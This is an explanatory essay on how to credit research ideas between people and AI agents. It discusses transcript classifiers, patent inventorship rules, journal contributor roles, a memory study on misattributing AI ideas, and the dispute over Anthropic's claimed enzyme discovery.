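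The most important problem is how to classify suggestions that the user accepts. When Claude proposes an approach and the user agrees, Claude had the idea and the user had the authority to refuse it, but the classifier has to credit the decision to one of them. In the invented project, the transcript contains about five planning decisions. The researcher clearly chose the question and requested an extra control, and the agent clearly chose the original controls. The hypothesis and the choice of experiment could be credited to either, because the agent proposed both after a remark from the researcher, who then accepted the top experiment on the agent's list. The researcher's planning share is 40% if both are credited to the agent and 80% if both are credited to the researcher, a range that includes the study's 70%.

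*Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026), a guide for outside researchers using Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, says that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if a question requires one, even when the conversation gives it little to go on. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude could decide that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Anthropic recommends offering an "n/a" option, and calls the tool's descriptions of groups of conversations interpretations, not objective measurements. The guidance concerns open-ended questions, which Claude answers in its own words, but the same objection seems to apply to a choice between "user" and "Claude" with nothing in between.

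Outside researchers might be able to test how much this matters. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups wrote their own questions for the tool. One group was METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, which received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. A group with this access could repeat the decision count with "both" and "cannot tell" as extra answers and see how much the 70% figure changes. But the pilot covered only individual users' accounts, so the same approach would not cover Anthropic's own researchers without a further agreement.

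### Tracing influence as well as authorship

The main alternative gives credit to both parties. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, an automated system that tracks requirements instead of decisions. A requirement is the smallest condition on the finished product that can be checked separately, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a plan for a day in New York.

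CoTrace uses a model to split each message into small actions and label each one "shaper", "executor" or "other". Shaper actions propose a goal, idea or requirement, and executor actions carry out work. The model then traces each requirement back to the messages that created, revised or deleted it. It rates the connection between the requirement and each earlier action that might have contributed as direct, implicit or absent, and this rating becomes an influence score. CoTrace adds up the scores of a speaker's shaper actions to measure how much that speaker shaped the requirement, and does the same for executor actions. It then combines the results across requirements into totals for whole goals.

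In the invented project, the agent would get direct credit for the requirement to test data order, and the researcher's earlier remark could count as an implicit connection. Anthropic's classifier would have to choose between the agent and the researcher. Implicit links also run from the AI to the user. The researchers sorted 30 requirements that users stated after some influence from the AI, and in 60% of them the user was reacting to something the AI had produced, such as a draft.

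Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations between people and commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for 11% to 26% of the shaping, depending on the type of task, and for 96% to 99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall goal but contributed more as goals became more specific. In data analysis, probably the closest of the four to research, the models eventually generated more requirements than the users did.

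CoTrace and Anthropic's classifier define execution differently, although their results look similar. If a user tells the agent to write in Python, Anthropic's classifier counts that as an execution decision by the user. CoTrace would treat the instruction as shaping, because it adds a requirement, and would credit execution to whoever wrote the code. This difference probably explains part of why users get 20% of execution decisions in Anthropic's results but only 1% to 4% of execution in CoTrace's.

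Kim and colleagues checked random samples by hand and report over 90% accuracy separately for extracting goals, extracting requirements and labelling influence. The steps build on one another, so their errors can accumulate. If each step were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, all three would be right for only about 73% of requirements. Kim and colleagues also compared different judge models and asked ten people to review CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations. On average, the participants rated its match with their own view above 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge, because people may adjust their view to fit the scores they are shown. After seeing the analysis, the participants lowered their ratings of their own share of the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, so people's memory of who did what is not a reliable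 standard either.

Two further experiments complicate tracking a single percentage over time. In simulations where models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave vague instructions. Assistants that had to send a message before using a tool contributed 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% for assistants that could act without comment. Kim and colleagues conclude that the more autonomous agents took less initiative in shaping goals. These agents may instead have made many of the same choices in their code, where a method that looks for stated requirements would be more likely to miss them. If so, an attribution score could fall when a company moves from chatbots to agents, even though the AI is deciding more.

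### Whole sessions, and evidence from outside the transcript

Some methods label a whole session or person instead of individual decisions. *SWE-chat* sorts users into types, such as "expert nitpickers", who keep correcting the agent, and "vague requesters", who leave decisions to it. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in "vibe coding", where people leave the code almost entirely to the agent. Anthropic has similarly labeled whole conversations with its chatbot, and reported that "directive" ones, in which the user delegates a complete task, rose from 27% to 39% of the total. These labels are simpler to apply, but they can't show who proposed a particular experiment, since a user who corrects every line of code may have accepted the agent's hypothesis without questioning it.

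*Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) makes such labels partly checkable. A model reads only the user's prompts, notes how far the user directs the agent or passively accepts its output, and must support each observation with a word-for-word quotation. It may also return no observations. Anthropic's classifier would be easier to check if it kept a quotation for each decision, though publishing the quotations would conflict with users' privacy.

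Human coders have used finer categories. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), two researchers coded interviews with 22 people about their conversations with a chatbot called Day. They assigned control to the human, the AI or a hybrid of the two, and wrote rules for unclear cases. If a person repeated what Day had said and nothing came of it, they credited only the AI. If the person did something in response, such as going to a shop, they also credited the human and the hybrid.

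*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), a design study, used evidence that session transcripts don't contain. Designers thought aloud while they worked with an AI agent. Coders watched the recordings and rated whether each of the agent's messages had no effect, a weak effect or a strong effect on what the designer considered next, counting only effects apparent from what the designer said or did.

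| Method | What it labels | Who gets credit for an accepted suggestion | Reported check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitzig and colleagues | Each decision in a coding session | Either the user or Claude | A reference model agreed on most sessions, for the study's classifiers in general |
| Kim and colleagues | Each requirement in a conversation | Direct credit for whoever stated the requirement, indirect credit for whoever prompted it | Over 90% accuracy by hand, for each of three components |
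| *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* | Passages from interviews | The AI, plus the human and a hybrid category if the person acted on it | Two coders, with written rules for unclear cases |
| *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* | Each message from the AI | No split: coders rate the message's effect on the person | Frequent meetings to settle edge cases |

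The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A 90% score for finding requirements is little evidence of how often a classifier would correctly identify the originator of a hypothesis.

An AI developer could combine the quick methods with the labor-intensive ones by asking a few dozen of its researchers to think aloud during ordinary sessions with an agent and running a transcript classifier on the same sessions. Cases where a researcher said "I was going to do that anyway" about a suggestion the classifier credited to the agent, or "I hadn't thought of that" about one it credited to the researcher, would give the developer some evidence about the classifier's error rate. Researchers who know they are being recorded may behave differently, though, and might claim more foresight than they had.

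## Who had the idea when a person and an AI worked it out together

Even a complete transcript of a person and an agent discussing a hypothesis may not settle who had the idea. In decision 2 of the invented project, the researcher remarked that the order of the training data might matter, and the agent then proposed that data order had caused the lower maths scores. The agent's claim was more definite, but it may have depended on the researcher's remark. This is joint ideation, in which a person and an AI system form an idea through their exchange, so an account that credits only one of them is incomplete.

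Courts, patent offices and scientific journals were settling credit for shared ideas long before anyone used AI agents in research. They wrote their rules mostly to decide who owns an invention or who is responsible for a paper, so the rules fit decision 2 imperfectly. The rules are still useful here because each one gives weight to a different part of the exchange.

### Four forms of joint ideation

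A person and an AI can work out an idea together in at least four ways, which differ in what the person contributes. Each row of the table describes one way decision 2 could have happened.

| Form | What the person contributes | Decision 2 in this form |
|---|---|---|
| The person frames, the AI fills in | The problem, and perhaps a direction to look in | The researcher asks what it is about the way the team feeds in data that could lower maths scores. The agent answers that it is the order |
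| The AI lists, the person selects | A choice among finished ideas | The agent lists eight possible causes, and the researcher picks data order |
| The AI proposes, the person repairs | A correction that changes the idea | The agent blames the amount of code. The researcher points out that an earlier model saw just as much code and kept its maths skill, so the order must be the difference |
| Both refine in turns | Several small changes, each a response to the last | The researcher wonders about order, the agent suggests that the code came too late, the researcher asks whether any late block of data would do the same, and the agent turns this into something a test could settle |

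The exchange as it happened is closest to framing and filling in, though the researcher also named the right variable in the remark. How much credit this deserves depends on how many other causes were plausible. If most people in the field would have suspected data order along with two or three other causes, the researcher narrowed the search very little. If there were forty plausible causes, picking out data order was most of the work, and the agent only had to state it more firmly.

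When the AI lists options and the person selects one, how much the person contributes depends on the list. Choosing the best of eight unranked causes takes research taste, but accepting the agent's top-ranked item, as the researcher did in decision 3, takes much less and may be no more than permission. A company could check this by looking at many of the same person's choices. Someone who picks the agent's top item 95 times out of 100 is probably not adding much, though they may weigh every list carefully and agree with the agent.

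Repairs to an idea are easier to credit, because the person has to state the objection and the idea changes afterwards. A repair can be a single sentence in a session where the agent wrote ten thousand words, so any measure of how much each side wrote will miss it.

Credit is hardest to divide when a person and an AI refine an idea in turns. Each contribution responds to the one before it, so the later ones would not exist without the earlier ones. When both parties were necessary to the result, it makes little sense to say that one of them supplied 40% of it.

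### The conception test and the Pannu factors

US patent law has detailed rules about who had an idea, because a patent must name its inventors and can be invalid if it leaves one out. A hypothesis about maths scores is not an invention, so suppose the company wants to patent a training method based on it. The method spreads the code evenly through training so that the model keeps its maths skill. It was the agent's top-ranked option in decision 3 and follows directly from the hypothesis in decision 2.

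The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, treats conception as the central question of inventorship. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) quotes the court's definition of conception as the formation, in the inventor's mind, of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor needs a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or a research plan. The idea must be so clear that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

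The researcher's remark that "data order may matter" fails this test because it doesn't specify which order is better or why, and somebody would have to run experiments to find out. The agent's hypothesis is more specific but still does not describe a training method. The complete idea first appears in the agent's list of experiments. If the agent were a person, it would have a much stronger claim to be the inventor.

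Courts also have rules for inventions with several contributors, known as the Pannu factors after the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998), a case that somewhat resembles decision 2. Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, had designed a plastic eye lens with smooth loops that would not snag the surrounding tissue. In October 1980 he met William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, who suggested making the lens from a single piece of plastic. Pannu later patented a one-piece lens with himself as the only inventor. When he sued Iolab for copying it, Iolab argued that the patent was invalid because it didn't name Link.

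The court ruled that a joint inventor must do three things:

- "contribute in some significant manner" to conceiving the invention or to making it work;
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention;
- "do more than merely explain to the real inventors well-known concepts" or the current state of the art.

Joint inventors do not have to work at the same time, contribute equally or contribute to every part of the patent. The court decided that a reasonable jury could find Link was an inventor, and sent the question back to the lower court. It rejected Iolab's argument that Link was the sole inventor, because Pannu had contributed his own ideas at the meeting.

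If the agent in decision 2 were a human colleague, it would probably meet all three conditions, since it supplied both the hypothesis and the method. It is less clear whether the researcher would. Like Link's suggestion, the researcher's remark was a brief contribution to a conversation, and it may have changed the outcome. But the researcher named only a general area, whereas Link named a feature that ended up in the patent. The remark might also fail the third condition, because people who train models already know that the order of the data can affect what a model learns.

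A contribution can be real and still too small to count. The law firm Manatt's *No Joint Inventorship When Contribution Is Insignificant* describes a dispute over Hormel's patent on a two-step method of precooking bacon. The court did not accept an equipment manufacturer as a joint inventor, noting that doing so would seem absurd when the important discoveries and refinements took place without the manufacturer present. The researcher was at least present for the whole of decision 2, but on this reasoning an early remark could count for nothing if the agent did all the later work.

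Patent law also treats a person as either an inventor or not, so even applying the Pannu factors perfectly would not give the researcher a share of the credit, such as 30%.

### What changes when one contributor is an AI

In 2019, Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents and named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor. He maintained that he had not contributed to the conception of either invention. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit ruled that only a human being can be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and nothing in the Act suggests another meaning. The court did not examine what DABUS had done, and it left open whether people can patent inventions they make with an AI system's help.

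Under this ruling, the agent in decision 2 cannot be an inventor, however much it contributed. The ruling concerns eligibility and is not evidence of who had the idea. In its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions, the USPTO (2024) acknowledged this difference, accepting that an AI system may do things that would count as inventorship if a human did them.

The 2024 guidance applied the Pannu factors even when one person had worked alone with an AI system. The person had to make a significant contribution to every claim in the patent (a claim is a numbered statement of what the patent covers). The office listed some guiding principles, and three of the four forms of joint ideation have a close match among them:

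- **Framing.** Someone who only presents a problem to the AI may not be an inventor. Someone who constructs a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be.
- **Selecting.** Recognising that the AI's output is an invention is not necessarily enough, particularly if its usefulness would be apparent to others in the field.
- **Repairing.** Someone who takes the output and makes a significant contribution to it may be an inventor.

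None of the principles directly covered a person and an AI taking turns to refine an idea. The office also said that owning or overseeing an AI system doesn't make someone an inventor, although a person who designs or trains a system to solve a specific problem might be one. That exception could matter to AI developers, whose staff train the agents they work with, but a general-purpose agent is not built to solve one specific problem about maths scores.

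The researcher in decision 2 would probably not have qualified as an inventor under the 2024 guidance. They did not design the remark to draw out a particular answer, and they accepted the agent's proposal unchanged. The office accepted that running a successful experiment on an AI system's output could sometimes show a significant contribution, but the agent launched the experiment too. The company could have had a working method but no patent, because there was no eligible inventor.

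In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of its 2024 guidance. It now applies the Pannu factors only when several people are involved, since an AI system is not a person and can't be a joint inventor. It treats AI systems as tools of the person who conceived the invention, like laboratory equipment, software and research databases, even though they may "generate ideas". When one person works with an AI system, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary test. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026), published in late November, the November 2025 guidance was still current, though the case law was likely to develop.

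The result for decision 2 is unclear under this version. The USPTO asks whether the person knew every element of the claimed invention clearly enough that only ordinary skill was needed to carry it out. The researcher may well have known them that clearly after reading the agent's proposal. But conception also means forming the idea, and the 2024 guidance cited a court decision in which appreciating and taking over another party's invention was not conception. If that also applies when the other party is a machine, the researcher did not conceive the method.

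Mondaq's *When AI Generates The Idea* imagines an engineer who asks an AI system how to charge batteries more efficiently without producing more heat. The system proposes a new design, and the engineer sees its value and tells a team to build it. The article tentatively concludes that the engineer may still be the inventor, having identified the problem, evaluated the solution and directed the work. The law firm Crowell & Moring is more cautious, and advises businesses not to assume that someone who gives an AI a broad objective and adopts its solution is the inventor. Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) considers three cases, which are using AI to refine an idea, developing a solution with AI, and letting AI generate a solution with little direction. The firm thinks the second can be the hardest to assess, and most joint ideation falls into that case.

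The uncertainty may rarely come to light. Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) explains that the USPTO generally presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors, and that it imposes no general duty to disclose the use of AI tools. The company would name the researcher, and the published patent might not mention the agent. Patent records can't be used to estimate how many ideas come from AI, because the rules don't allow an AI to be named as an inventor.

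The firm's advice on records is more useful. It tells companies to note what each person conceived, what the AI supplied and when the solution became definite, which it considers more useful than estimating a percentage of AI involvement. A provenance record needs much the same facts. But a company that keeps them for a patent has an incentive to emphasise the human part, since the patent depends on it. It might want to emphasise the AI's part when it describes its research to investors.

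### Credit by role

Scientific journals increasingly state what each author did instead of only listing names. Many use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, a list of 14 roles that includes methodology, software, formal analysis, supervision and writing. The role closest to having an idea is conceptualization, which CRediT defines as "Ideas; formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims". Several people can hold the same role, and journals can let authors mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting.

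CRediT fits joint ideation better than patent law does, because the researcher and the agent could both have the conceptualization role in decision 2. Which of them led would still be a matter of opinion, since the researcher chose the question and the agent formed the hypothesis. CRediT also puts both contributions in the same role, so a paper in which a person chose the question and an AI system produced every hypothesis could have the same conceptualization entry as one in which their parts were reversed.

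An AI system would not normally appear in these statements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires authors to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept accountability for it. An AI system could meet the requirement to contribute, but it is excluded because it cannot be accountable in the way a person can. As in patent law, the reason has little to do with whether it had the idea. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that journals and conferences prohibit AI co-authors and that researchers often hide how they use AI.

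Agents4Science was a one-day online conference in October 2025, which Bianchi and colleagues organised partly to get around this secrecy. They asked for papers with an AI system as the first author. They received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete, and accepted 48. For each of four stages of the work, the human authors had to choose one of four categories:

| Category | Reported contribution |
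|---|---|
| A | At least 95% human |
| B | 50–95% human |
| C | 50–95% AI |
| D | At least 95% AI |

The stages were hypothesis development, experimental design and implementation, analysis and interpretation, and writing. The most common pattern among submissions was category D at every stage, reported for 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Authors reported more human involvement in forming hypotheses and designing experiments than in analysing data and writing.

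Bianchi and colleagues think the lower share of category D among accepted papers suggests that better work had more human involvement. That may be true, but the share was 14.9% of 48 papers, or about seven. If accepted papers had matched the submissions, there would have been about 11, and a gap of four papers could easily be chance. The share of papers that reported a majority AI contribution (C or D) at every stage was almost the same in both groups, at 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

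The figures are also self-reported, and the authors had a reason to rate the AI's contribution highly because the conference was seeking AI-led research. They might have chosen lower categories for a journal that discouraged AI use. Nobody independently checked the categories, and there was no common unit for measuring a percentage of hypothesis development.

In decision 2, the researcher would have to choose between B and C. They could pick B because they asked the question and pointed to data order, or C because the agent produced the hypothesis. Nearly every jointly formed idea would fall into one of these two categories, since each ranges from an even split to a 95% majority. So the scheme is good at identifying research where one party did almost everything, but least informative about collaborations.

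Authors could also describe in their own words what had gone wrong, and some of these comments are more specific than the categories. One author wrote that the AI struggled to produce novel or complex experimental ideas beyond the templates it had been given. Comments like this show which part of the work people had to supply, although this one describes models from 2025. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar stage-by-stage checklist, and leaving room for a sentence or two about each stage would probably be worth the extra effort.

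### Whether the person would have had the idea anyway

Another approach is to ask what would have happened without the AI. The agent saved a few hours if the researcher would have reached the data-order hypothesis by the next morning, but its contribution was essential if they would never have reached it. This question matters more than authorship for measuring how much AI speeds up research, because an AI system could propose hundreds of ideas that its users were about to have themselves.

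The main difficulty is that a company can rerun the agent without the researcher's remark, but can't rerun the researcher's day without the agent. Comparing many researchers who have an agent with many who don't would give an average effect, which would not settle who had the idea in any single case.

Asking whether each contributor was necessary can also give odd answers. If the researcher and the agent would each have reached the hypothesis alone, neither seems to deserve any credit, but if both were necessary, each seems to deserve all of it. In practice, an investigator would have to ask the researcher whether they would have thought of it without the agent, and the answer would depend on what the researcher remembers about where the idea came from.

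### How well people remember whose idea it was

Psychologists have long known that people sometimes mistake other people's ideas for their own, an error called unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the older research. The leading explanation is that people infer where an idea came from, rather than remembering it with its source attached. They go by features of the memory, such as how detailed it is or what they remember thinking at the time. When those features are weak, they rely on cues such as how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind.

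People are more likely to misremember who produced something when their own material resembles someone else's. In one experiment, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences the experimenter gave them, and were later wrong about the source of much of the material. Researchers have found similar errors in group brainstorming. People who write programs but aren't professional programmers also often claim copied code as their own.

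An AI agent could make such errors common because it responds to the user's exact problem in fluent text that the user can edit immediately. Zindulka and colleagues tested memory for ideas directly in a preregistered experiment with 184 adults in the US and UK. The experiment had two parts, about six days apart.

In the first part, each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans, and entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each. For four of the problems they had to copy their ideas from the answers of a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, and for the other four the chatbot was locked. They then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half of them. This produced all four combinations of a human or AI idea with a human or AI sentence.

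In the second part, which fewer than 10% of participants had guessed would be about remembering their earlier work, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. The table shows how often their answers were right, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

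| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI supplied the idea and participants wrote the sentence themselves, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so they would have done better by guessing at random. When the idea was theirs and the AI wrote the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time. In both kinds of mistake, participants credited the idea to whoever had written the sentence.

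The test may have encouraged this. It showed participants the sentences but not the original keywords, and 58% of them mentioned writing style as a clue to whether they had used AI. Writing style is reasonable evidence of who wrote a sentence, but poor evidence of who had the idea. An AI researcher trying to remember where last month's hypothesis came from may likewise have only a memo as evidence.

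Participants did not realize how unreliable their memories were. When they had done everything themselves, they identified the source of an idea with 92% accuracy and an average confidence of 85 out of 100. When they had written a sentence about an AI's idea, their accuracy fell to 38%, but their confidence fell only to 80. In that second situation, they were less than one point more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so asking people how sure they are would not help an investigator find the mistakes. At the end, participants also overestimated their overall accuracy on ideas by about 12%.

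Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates memory from lucky guesses. They estimate that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised, compared with 62% of the sentences. They treat these as rough averages, because the model doesn't fully capture how the answers for different items were related.

The study is careful, but AI researchers may remember where ideas came from better than its participants did. Someone who types 40 short ideas about other people's problems in an hour or so has little reason to remember any of them. A hypothesis that leads to a month of work is more memorable, and a researcher who cares about credit may pay attention to where it came from. But a researcher may also talk to agents all day and be asked about events from six months ago rather than six days ago. Experiments with working researchers would be more informative, and an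 AI developer could run one cheaply because it has the transcripts to check the answers against.

### Surveys that ask researchers who had the idea

The memory experiment suggests that when researchers are asked who had their ideas, their answers could depend heavily on who did the writing. Developers and outsiders will still be tempted to survey researchers, because that takes much less work than reading transcripts.

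Suppose AI systems supplied 40 of a team's last 100 ideas, and the team remembers as accurately as the participants did. If people wrote up all 100 ideas, the team would credit the AI with about 20. About 15 of these would be the AI's (37.7% of 40), and about five would be the team's (7.6% of 60). If agents wrote up all 100, the team would credit the AI with about 53 ideas, of which 32 would be the AI's and 21 or 22 the team's. A survey could therefore show the AI's share of ideas more than doubling only because agents had started writing the memos.

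The error rates for researchers are unknown, so these numbers are not a reliable basis for correcting a real survey. They are still a reason to ask who wrote up each idea, and to be suspicious of a trend that coincides with a change in who writes up the ideas.

Researchers could answer survey questions about a decision on the day they make it, before the experiment succeeds or fails, because people may be keener to claim an idea that worked. They could also have the transcript open as they answer. Neither is possible in a survey about the past year, so its results deserve much less weight than those of a survey that samples a few decisions each week.

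The wording also matters, because "Who had the idea?" forces people to divide something that may not be divisible, and participants in the experiment could not answer "both". Adding "both" and "can't tell" would make the answers more honest but less informative, since "both" could cover anything from a vague remark to a long exchange between equals. Questions about specific events are better. For decision 2, a survey could ask who first mentioned data order (the researcher), who first stated that it was the cause (the agent), and who could have rejected the hypothesis (the researcher). None of these questions requires an opinion about whose idea it was, and anyone with the transcript could check the answers.

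## Discoveries in which the AI's credit was disputed

A transcript can show who first mentioned an idea in a session, but someone else may already have published it or been working on it privately. Since 2025, outsiders have challenged three prominent claims of AI discovery on these grounds. The claims concern an enzyme system in viruses, a hypothesis about how genes spread between bacteria, and a list of open problems in mathematics.

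### The enzyme system in phages

The most recent dispute began with Anthropic's post *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), which credited Claude with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic had formed a biology research group that spring.

The discovery is a group of genes in bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. One of the genes codes for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to it are a partner gene and a row of regularly spaced DNA repeats. A similar row occurs in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, so the resemblance attracted a lot of attention. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase, but does not know what it does.

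Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as a test case for automating this kind of search, as they explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint behind the announcement. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, they asked Claude to look through a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. The prompt directed the agents to undescribed partner genes beside the enzyme and did not mention repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. Specialists already knew that reverse transcriptases in bacteria often work with a partner protein and with RNA from the same stretch of DNA. The prompt therefore told the agents where to search without specifying what they would find.

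About 950 agents then worked for 21 hours, examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and cutting about 3,500 candidates down to 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). During the search, a supervising agent sent another agent to check the DNA just ahead of an unusual group of reverse transcriptase genes. That agent read the DNA as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote in its log that it could see an array of repeats by eye. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the scientific literature and wrote a report for Anthropic's scientists. People therefore set the question, and agents made most of the research decisions between the prompt and the report.

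Anthropic's own scientists did the first checks, and Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two of them. The scientists reexamined a published 2022 experiment, in which other researchers had measured the RNA that a phage called SA1 produces during infection, and found many short RNAs from the repeats. They also put the repeats into *E. coli*, which produced short RNAs too. Neither check showed that the enzyme is active or uses these RNAs, and no journal has yet reviewed the preprint. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, read a draft and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". There is good evidence that the repeats exist and that cells copy them into RNA, but laboratory tests can't show who noticed the repeats first.

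### What other people already knew about ART

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* reviews the published work, which came closer to ART than the word "novel" might suggest. The table also includes the unpublished work of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, as he describes it.

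| Year | Work | What it covered | Public before the announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Genome of MarsHill, a phage from US pig farms | The enzyme, and a proposal that an RNA goes with it | Yes |
| 2022 | Infection experiment with the phage SA1 | Measurements that include RNA from the repeats, which the original researchers did not study | Yes |
| 2022 onwards | Mestre's group in Copenhagen | The enzymes and the RNAs associated with them | No |
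| 2023 | Paper on the phage DC4 | The observation that every giant staphylococcus phage examined has a reverse transcriptase | Yes |

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reported Mestre's complaint that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* summarises more of the Times report, in which Mestre said that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts about the enzymes, and that his group had analysed the same 2022 infection data as Anthropic. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude also had access to his lab's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

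Mestre's group calls the systems "jumbotrons" because they occur in unusually large phages known as jumbo phages. Mestre also disputes Anthropic's description of them. He considers them retrons, a known type of reverse transcriptase system that makes DNA from an RNA template, and nothing like CRISPR.

He suggests the match arose either because his unpublished work somehow reached the model through training or because Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" implies. He considers the second explanation more plausible. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work.

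According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The company did not respond to CNN's later request for comment. When Anthropic updated its post on 28 October, it kept the claim about high-level direction.

### Whether Claude needed Mestre's work

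The match between the two findings is weaker grounds for suspicion than it seems. The search ended with 20 finalists, and many laboratories study reverse transcriptases. Any laboratory with unpublished work on any of the 20 could have made the same complaint. The shared dataset is also weak evidence if only a few public experiments have measured RNA during infection by a jumbo phage.

Other researchers were close to similar results. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers released a preprint about comparable repeats beside a different family of enzymes, which they had found with a model trained only on DNA. Two groups could quite possibly reach ART separately once the genomes were public.

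In Anthropic's preprint, the researchers also tested whether models can detect the repeats, by giving seven of the company's models the same sequences and asking them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models detected the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, the detection rate fell to 32% for one of them, and in 39% of those attempts the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. Yoon and colleagues also traced the behaviour to internal signals in the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA in general.

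These results make it less likely that Claude needed Mestre's drafts to recognise the pattern, since a capable model usually sees it when given the right DNA. But because the test supplied that DNA, it doesn't explain why the supervising agent sent a colleague to that region. Knowledge from a draft, or a hint from a scientist, would have made the most difference at that step.

Anthropic could test whether the drafts influenced the model through training by searching its training data for them, or by asking the model, without showing it any DNA, what lies beside this enzyme's gene in jumbo phages. A detailed answer would suggest that they did, but a poor one would be only weak evidence that they didn't, because a model may be influenced by a document that it can't recite. The settings on Mestre's account matter too, because since 2025 Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed the company to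 train on chats with the user's permission.

The second explanation depends on details of the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Experts can influence a search without hinting at the answer, through their choice of enzyme, their instructions about partner genes and their criteria for an interesting candidate. But the authors' expertise is not evidence that anyone steered the agents towards ART. The number of earlier searches, and any changes the team made to the prompt after seeing their results, would also matter.

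Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, thought the work still showed a real shift, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data. That seems right, and it could be true even if humans contributed a great deal. Anthropic wrote in its post that Claude discovered the system "autonomously", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the discovery "Claude-led". Reuters described Claude only as having helped, in *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). All three descriptions could apply to the same 21 hours, depending on whether the discovery includes choosing the enzyme and testing the repeats in the laboratory.

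Mestre's complaint also combines the question of who knew about ART first with the question of whether Claude's finding derived from his. Dated drafts could settle the first question, and they would help because accounts differ on whether his group had found the RNAs by 2022 or only by about 2025. The second question needs different evidence, because Claude could have found ART independently even if Mestre had known about it for four years.

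### Google's co-scientist and a secret answer

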